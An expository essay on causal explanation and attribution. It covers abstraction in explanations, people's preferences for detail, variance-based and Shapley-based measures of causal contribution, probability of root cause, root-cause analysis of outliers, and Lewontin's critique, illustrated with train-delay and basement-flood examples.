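Marcellesi raises a closely related problem. Someone casts a spell over a sample of table salt, which then dissolves in water. If the cause is a variable with the values "hexed salt" and "diamond", Woodward's test implies that the sample dissolved because it was hexed salt, since replacing it with a diamond would have changed the outcome. Strevens's method handles this better, provided that it keeps a condition only if no weaker condition it implies would have been enough. Being salt is enough for the sample to dissolve, so the method leaves the spell out of the explanation.

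### Replies on the choice of variables

Thomas Blanchard replies to Franklin-Hall on interventionist grounds, arguing that moderately abstract explanations best identify changes that would have altered the outcome. In the pigeon case, "scarlet and not cyan" identifies one such change and leaves out green and blue. "Red and not red" identifies every change to the card that would have stopped the pecking. An experimenter following the long list would have to remove every possible stimulus, although only the card was present, and would not learn which stimulus that was. This is a good reason to stop at red, and it needs no theory of natural properties. It does assume that an explanation should describe what actually happened, and Franklin-Hall's requirements do not include this.

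Woodward's later work adds the idea of conditional irrelevance, which does not depend on finding the single best variable. In the earlier example, a basement with two pumps floods when their total falls below 20 litres a minute. If the total is 25, the basement stays dry whether the first pump lifts 15 litres and the second 10, or the first lifts 5 and the second 20. The split between the pumps is irrelevant to the flood, conditional on the total. More generally, lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome when a higher-level variable affects the outcome, and any change to the lower-level variables that keeps the higher-level one fixed would leave the outcome the same. Someone who knows the total can ignore the split without losing any information about what would have prevented the flood.

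Which details are irrelevant depends on what needs explaining. If the second pump uses more electricity, the split matters to the owner's bill. Details can also be only approximately irrelevant. At a given temperature and volume, almost any arrangement of a gas's molecules gives the same pressure, but a few very unusual ones would not.

Conditional irrelevance does not defeat Franklin-Hall's objection by itself. Given that something happened that was enough to make the pigeon peck, it is also irrelevant whether this was a red card or a tickle. Conditional irrelevance therefore justifies leaving details out but does not determine where to stop. That is still enough for the owner to answer someone who insists that only the lowest level truly explains. Describing each pump separately explains whether the basement floods no better than giving the total does, and neither does describing the molecules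 in each pump, so long as they affect the flood only through the total.

### What people prefer

Franklin-Hall and Weslake both judge theories of depth partly by whether they fit the explanations that scientists give. The reviewers of Strevens's book note that he describes his aim as purely descriptive. Psychologists can test some of these claims, at least for people in general.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that measures of average strength cannot distinguish a drug that helps every patient equally from one that helps half of them twice as much and the rest not at all. In three experiments published in 2018, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo found that people more readily accepted causal and explanatory claims when a relationship was stable across circumstances, even when its average strength was the same. They also found signs that people regard stable relationships as better guides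 to action, which would be a sensible reason for the preference.

Other experiments suggest that people like detail whether or not it helps explain anything. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor asked people to judge explanations from several sciences, some of which included information about smaller parts or more basic processes. People rated these explanations higher, even though the added information was irrelevant to their logic. Earlier studies had found the same effect when researchers added irrelevant neuroscience to psychological explanations.

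In 2017 Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues compared abstract explanations, of the kind Strevens recommends, with versions containing concrete details. Participants generally preferred the concrete versions and often did not rate them lower for including causally irrelevant facts. They did give lower ratings to concrete explanations that failed to convey the properties that caused the event.

These findings count against the claim that people ordinarily prefer explanations that leave out everything that made no difference. They are weaker evidence about scientists, who are trained in what to leave out, and they do not show that irrelevant detail makes an explanation deeper. No theory discussed here counts such detail in an explanation's favor. Details may make a story easier to picture or believe, and lower-level vocabulary may lead people to assume that an expert has found a mechanism.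 The owner of a flooded basement may find an explanation more convincing if it mentions that the pump stopped at 2.14 a.m., but the basement would still have flooded if the pump had stopped a minute later.

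## How much credit a cause deserves when it was itself caused

An owner who knows that the storm cut the power and that the power cut flooded the basement may still want to know how much each mattered. If she wants the electricity company to pay for part of the damage, someone has to decide how large a part. There are two reasonable ways to measure this. They can give different results for a cause that has its own cause in the model, such as the power cut, but they give the same result for a cause that has none, such as the storm.

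### What passes through a cause and what begins there

Late trains make the arithmetic easier than floods do. Train B waits for passengers from train A, and train C waits for passengers from train B. Let X, P and Y be the number of minutes by which A, B and C run later than on an average day. Each train passes on the delay it inherits and adds some independent variation of its own:

- X := N_X, where N_X has a variance of 4
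- P := X + N_P, where N_P has a variance of 1
- Y := P + N_Y, where N_Y has a variance of 1

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. So P has a variance of 5, and Y has a variance of 6.

If a controller holds train B for an extra minute, train C leaves a minute later, regardless of train A. The total effect of P on Y is therefore one minute per minute. But a manager may want to know how much of the variation in C's delays is due to train B. If B always left at its usual time, whatever A did, the variance of Y would fall from 6 to 1, so 5/6 of it passes through P. If B still waited for A but added no variation of its own, the variance would fall only from 6 to 5, so only 1/6 of it originates at P. Another 4/6 comes from X, and the remaining 1/6 originates at Y.

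If B were the first train of the day, it would have no delay to inherit, so the share of Y's variance that passes through it would equal the share that begins there. If B instead only copied A's delay, so that P := X, the variance of Y would be 5, with 4/5 of it passing through P and none beginning there. Holding B back for a minute would still delay C by a minute. Likewise, the pump in the flood model adds no variation of its own, since M := P, but its stopping still raises the chance of a flood by 0.7.

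An earlier cause can therefore take away all of a later cause's share of the original variation without reducing the later cause's effect. A passenger who wants to know what will happen if train B leaves late can ignore train A, but a manager deciding which train's crew to retrain has to consider it.

The same split appears when statisticians divide up variance one variable at a time. If they take X first, X accounts for 4 of the 6 units, P adds 1, and 1 is left over. If they take P first, P accounts for 5 and X for none, because P screens off X from Y. Both sums are correct. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, give conditions under which each part of such a sum also describes an effect, and every part meets them in this chain. The 4 that X gets when taken first reflects its total effect, and the 0 it gets after P reflects its direct effect, which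 is its effect when P is held fixed.

Saarela and Karvanen treat the order in which causes are considered as part of the question. Suppose researchers want to know why some social groups wait longer than others for hospital treatment. Social group affects health, and health affects how quickly a hospital treats someone. Taking social group first counts all of its influence, including the part that works through health. Taking health first leaves only the differences between groups among equally ill patients, which may be what someone investigating unfair treatment wants to know.

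### Crediting a variable with what it adds

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, turned the share that begins at a variable into a general measure, the intrinsic causal contribution. They first rewrite every variable as a function of noise terms. For the trains, substituting one equation into the next gives

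Y = N_X + N_P + N_Y

P's contribution is the reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning N_P. If uncertainty means variance, and N_T stands for the noise terms that we already know, this is

E[Var(Y | N_T)] − E[Var(Y | N_T, N_P)]

For the trains the answer is 1, whichever other noise terms we know.

Calling this a causal contribution may seem odd, because people usually can't set a noise term directly. Janzing and colleagues justify it with what they call structure-preserving interventions. An ordinary intervention would cut P off from X. In a structure-preserving one, the controller checks how late train A is, draws a random number from the same distribution as N_P, and makes B later than A by that amount. Records of all three trains would show the usual pattern, but the controller's random draws would now produce 1/6 of the variance in C's delays, so that share is an effect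 of something the controller does.

The last step is needed because noise terms can interact, and then the reduction depends on which of them we already know. Janzing and colleagues average over all the possible orders by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a payoff by giving each player the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join.

DoWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, part of the guide to a software library for causal analysis, applies the method to 1,000 simulated sets of delays in which A's own delays are typically five times as large as those that B and C add. The method attributes about 92% of the variance in C's delays to train A. The guide also compares a variable to someone at a charity event who is handed the donation box. A person who passes it on without putting anything in has contributed nothing to the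 collection. But that person could still have greatly reduced the collection by taking the box.

In the flood model, if we take the noise terms in causal order, 10% of the variance in flooding originates with the storm, 27% with the power supply and 63% with the state of the ground. These figures describe how flooding varies across nights, so they don't show where Tuesday's flood began. A rare storm can account for little of the variance and still have started a particular flood.

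The shares also depend on equations that data may not determine. Let Y be 1 if the player in Pearl's coin-guessing game wins and 0 if she loses. Knowing only her guess doesn't help us predict Y, but if we already know how the coin landed, her guess tells us whether she won. If we average over the two orders in which we could learn the guess and the coin's result, her guess gets half the variance of Y. In the casino that pays out at random, the guess gets none, although experiments on guesses give the same results in both games. Janzing and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure.

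One alternative is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the coin is part of Y's noise term, the guess must come first, and it gets no share in either casino. But if the modeller makes the coin a separate variable, both orders are allowed and the guess again gets half. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the measure to the inputs of neural networks, shows that the two kinds of average always agree when the inputs are independent.

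### Leaving out the first train

Suppose a modeller has no records of train A and includes only P and Y. All the variation that B inherits from A now goes into P's noise term, which has a variance of 5. P's intrinsic share of the variance in Y rises from 1/6 to 5/6, although nothing about the railway has changed.

Janzing and colleagues accept this and reply that it is what "intrinsic" should mean. P's intrinsic contribution is whatever it does not inherit from the other variables in the model, and if the model omits train A, P inherits nothing. This definition is reasonable, but it means the measure shows only where variation enters a chosen set of variables, not how much credit P deserves regardless of that choice.

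A cause's share of the credit also depends on which of its own causes the model includes. If the modeller adds the signal faults that delay train A, A's share falls. If she adds everything that delays A, its share falls to zero, and the same happens to the signal faults when she adds all their causes. The process ends only at pure chance or at a variable whose causes she leaves out.

P's total effect on Y stays at one minute per minute whether the model includes train A, its signal faults or neither.

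### Where one outcome began

Someone who asks for the root cause of Tuesday's flood wants to know where on that night things started to go wrong. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, define this for a single case. A variable V is a root cause of an outcome W if it meets two conditions:

- Some change to V would have changed W in this case.
- No other variable in the model affects W by way of V in this case.

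In a chain of yes-or-no variables, the definition requires that V make a difference to the outcome and that nothing earlier make a difference to V. Both conditions depend on what would have happened in a particular case, which nobody can observe, so Lu and colleagues calculate the probability that V meets them given what we know about the case.

By the earlier calculation, the probability that Tuesday's flood would have happened even with the pump running is 0.125, and in that case none of the earlier events was its root cause. With the remaining probability of 0.875, the flood would not have happened without the power cut. The probability that the power would have failed without the storm is 0.1, so the power cut is the root cause with probability 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.0875. The storm is the root cause with probability 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875. The pump stops only when the power fails, so its stopping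 cannot be the root cause.

| Event | Total effect on the chance of a flood | Probability that Tuesday's flood needed it | Probability that it was the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.315 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Power cut | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.0875 |
| Pump's stopping | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0 |
| None of these | | | 0.125 |

The storm never ranks above the power cut in the first two columns of figures. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever every route from an earlier cause runs through a later one, the earlier cause's effect cannot be larger than the later one's, even given what we know about the case. The probability of necessity also tends to favour the later link, while the probability of root cause can favour either. If a lorry had hit the pole on a calm night, the storm's figure would be 0 and the power cut's would be 0.875.

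This also shows why an experiment may not be enough to find a root cause. The electrician's coin tosses show that a power cut raises the chance of a flood by 0.7, but not whether Tuesday's trouble began with the power supply or with the weather. *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2022) makes the same point about medicine, where a randomised trial can show that something causes a disease without showing that it was the first disturbance in an otherwise healthy body.

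Because causation is not always transitive, tracing a chain backwards one link at a time is an unreliable way to apply the definition. Suppose a house has a generator that starts exactly when the mains fails, so the lights are always on. During a mains failure, the generator keeps the lights on, but it is not a root cause alone because the mains failure started it. The mains failure is not a root cause alone either, because it makes no difference to the lights. By Lu and colleagues' definition, the two together are a root cause.

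To calculate these probabilities from data, Lu and colleagues need the joint distribution of the variables and an ordering that puts causes before effects, but not a complete causal graph. They also assume monotonicity, no confounding and a form of cross-world independence. They concede that such assumptions are strong and that data generally cannot test them.

Their medical example uses an invented network in which lack of exercise and an unhealthy diet can lead to heart disease, which can lead to high blood pressure. For a patient with all of these, along with heartburn and chest pain, heart disease has the largest effect, 0.72. But the probability that it is the root cause is only 0.24, compared with 0.34 for lack of exercise, 0.19 for diet and 0.22 for none of the recorded variables. If a doctor knows only that the patient has high blood pressure, heart disease becomes the most probable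 root cause among the recorded variables, at 0.30, and the probability that none of them is the root cause is 0.37.

The definition captures a real difference between Tuesday's power cut and one caused by a lorry. But the storm counts as a root cause partly because the flood model includes none of the storm's own causes. If the model included the previous week's weather, much of the storm's 0.7875 might be credited to the low pressure that produced it. The measure therefore has the same limit as the intrinsic contribution. The root cause is also not always the best thing to change, although Lu and colleagues warn that fixing a later link may bring only temporary relief. Nobody can stop the storm, but a battery would protect the basement from every power cut.

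### Looking for root causes in data

Engineers and medical researchers often start with an unusual measurement and want to know which variable it came from. Choosing the variable furthest from its normal value generally doesn't work, as Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) show in *Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition*. They consider diseases caused by a single gene, and try to identify that gene in a patient by comparing the patient's measurements with other people's.

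In the train example, suppose a controller speeds up train C by one minute for every minute that train A is late, so that Y := P − X + N_Y. A's delays then cancel out before they reach C, and C's delay has a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes, compared with 2.2 for B. One day A runs as usual and B breaks down, which makes both B and C ten minutes late. B is about 4.5 standard deviations from normal and C is about 7.1, so C looks like the problem even though B broke down.

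*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) compares each variable with the value expected from its direct causes. Given A's delay, B's delay should vary by only about a minute, so ten minutes is extraordinary. C's ten minutes is as expected given the delays of A and B, so the method identifies B as the root cause. The paper then uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for an extreme outcome among the variables that lead to it.

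Their method requires a known causal graph. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) shows how to get a short list of possible root causes when the graph is unknown, provided that the disturbance is strong and spreads according to the usual equations. The list contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that are in a causal loop with them. One application is cloud computing, where a fault in one service can set off thousands of alerts in others.

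Even when these methods find the variable where an anomaly began, they may not show how it occurred, a shortcoming that *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) criticises in earlier work. For example, if train B's record shows a ten-minute delay, the train may have broken down or the station clock may have been wrong, and only the breakdown would delay train C.

Medical versions of the idea treat a root cause as a shock to a variable's noise term. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2022) estimates each patient's noise terms, uses them to predict who has the disease, and counts a variable as a root cause for a patient if its Shapley value is above zero. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) explains why doctors need a different score from engineers who look for extreme values. The engineers'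 score depends on how improbable an event more extreme than the one that occurred would be, but doctors want to remove a disease whether its symptoms are mild or severe.

*Discovering root causal genes with high-throughput perturbations* applies this approach to 513 people in a study of macular degeneration, an eye disease, and 137 in a study of multiple sclerosis. Measurements of gene activity in patients are rarely enough to show which genes control which others, so the researchers also used laboratory experiments that disturb genes in cells and record how other genes respond. They worked out a causal order from these experiments and combined it with the patients' measurements to score each gene for each patient. The highest-scoring genes belonged to processes that biologists had already linked to the two diseases, and these genes also divided the patients into subgroups.

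This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because many genes that are not root causes belong to the same processes. The researchers' method also did much better than others on simulated data, where they knew the root causes. Nobody knows the root causes in the patients, and confirming one would require showing that correcting the gene prevents the disease and that nothing earlier had disturbed the gene.

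### Causes that multiply

The trains' delays add up, which is why it makes sense to say that four of the six units of variance come from train A. Many causes do not combine in this way. Let A be the number of hours for which the power is off and B the number of millimetres by which the water rises each hour, so that the depth of the flood is

Y = A × B

In the earlier example, five hours at six millimetres an hour left the water 30 millimetres deep. If either cause were zero, there would be no water, so each is responsible for all 30 millimetres.

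The geneticist Richard Lewontin stated the general objection in 1974: when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. His paper, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted 2006), gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

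Comparing the flood with a normal night does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the power is normally off for two hours and the water rises three millimetres an hour, which gives a depth of 6 millimetres. The flood is 24 millimetres deeper than that. If we lengthen the power cut first, it accounts for 9 of the 24 and the faster water for 15. If we speed up the water first, the power cut accounts for 18 and the water for 6. The Shapley value averages the two results, giving 13.5 to the power cut and 10.5 to the water. This may be a fair compromise, but neither share equals the reduction in depth from undoing that change alone. Restoring the power after two hours would have made the flood 18 millimetres shallower, and slowing the water to its normal rate would have made it 15 millimetres shallower.

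Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation across many cases instead of dividing up a single outcome. Heritability, for example, is the share of the variance in a trait that goes with genetic differences. Lewontin objected that people wrongly used it to judge whether changing the environment could alter the trait. Heritability can be 1 in a population where a simple change of environment would alter the trait completely, just as train B can have no share of the variance and still have its full effect on train C.

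He also objected that such shares are local, meaning that they describe only the population measured. Suppose that in one town power cuts last one or three hours and the water rises two or four millimetres an hour, with all four combinations equally common. The variance in depth is 14, of which 9 is associated with the length of the power cut, 4 with the rate and 1 with the interaction between them. In a drier town, power cuts again last one or three hours, but the water rises zero or two millimetres an hour, with all four combinations still equally common. The variance there is 6, of which only 1 is associated with the length of the power cut. The share associated with length is therefore 64% in the first town and 17% in the second, although the same equation holds in both.

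Removing a source of variation can even increase the total. If the water in the first town always rose four millimetres an hour, the variance in depth would go up from 14 to 16. The railway manager could use variance shares to predict what would happen if a train stopped adding delays, but a town engineer who did the same would be wrong. *Diversity and its causes*, which restates Lewontin's argument, raises the question of which mix of genes and environments should count as standard. Researchers could choose an even mix, the mix history has produced or one that suits their interests, and each choice may give different shares.

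Taylor (2006) argues in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors, and so obscure how hard it is to trace observed differences between plant varieties and locations to the particular genes and conditions responsible. The basement example avoids this objection because hours and millimetres are measurable, but there is still more than one way to divide the credit.

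Lewontin's argument leaves part of Janzing and colleagues' method intact. Rewriting variables as noise terms handles inheritance, so train B gets no credit for delays it inherits from train A. It does not handle interaction, because noise terms can also multiply each other. When they do, averaging over orders is a convention for dividing what the causes produced together. Saarela and Karvanen prefer to group causes that play a similar role and credit them jointly, without dividing the interaction.

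Defenders of Shapley values can point out that these are the only scores that meet certain requirements. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) relies on a result of this kind for scores based on noise terms. But *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) starts from different requirements and arrives at a different score, based on ordinary interventions. If train A is four minutes late and B is five, the noise-based score attributes four minutes of C's expected delay to A and one to B. The intervention-based score attributes two minutes to A and three to B. Each score is unique given its requirements, so choosing between them depends on which requirements to adopt.

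The probability of root cause avoids Lewontin's objection because it does not divide an outcome among its causes. If a fire needs both a match and oxygen, and neither depends on the other, both are root causes, and Lu and colleagues also count the pair as a root cause. Lewontin thought it worthwhile to find out which of two alternative causes produced an outcome, and he distinguished this from dividing an outcome between causes that worked together.

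Total effects are affected too, but less. An extra hour without power adds as many millimetres as the water rises in an hour, so the effect differs from night to night and its average differs between the two towns. The equation, Y = A × B, stays the same. A homeowner who knows it can work out how much a battery or a drain would reduce the water on any night, without deciding how much of the water to attribute to each cause. Lewontin likewise wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each combination of genes and environment produces.
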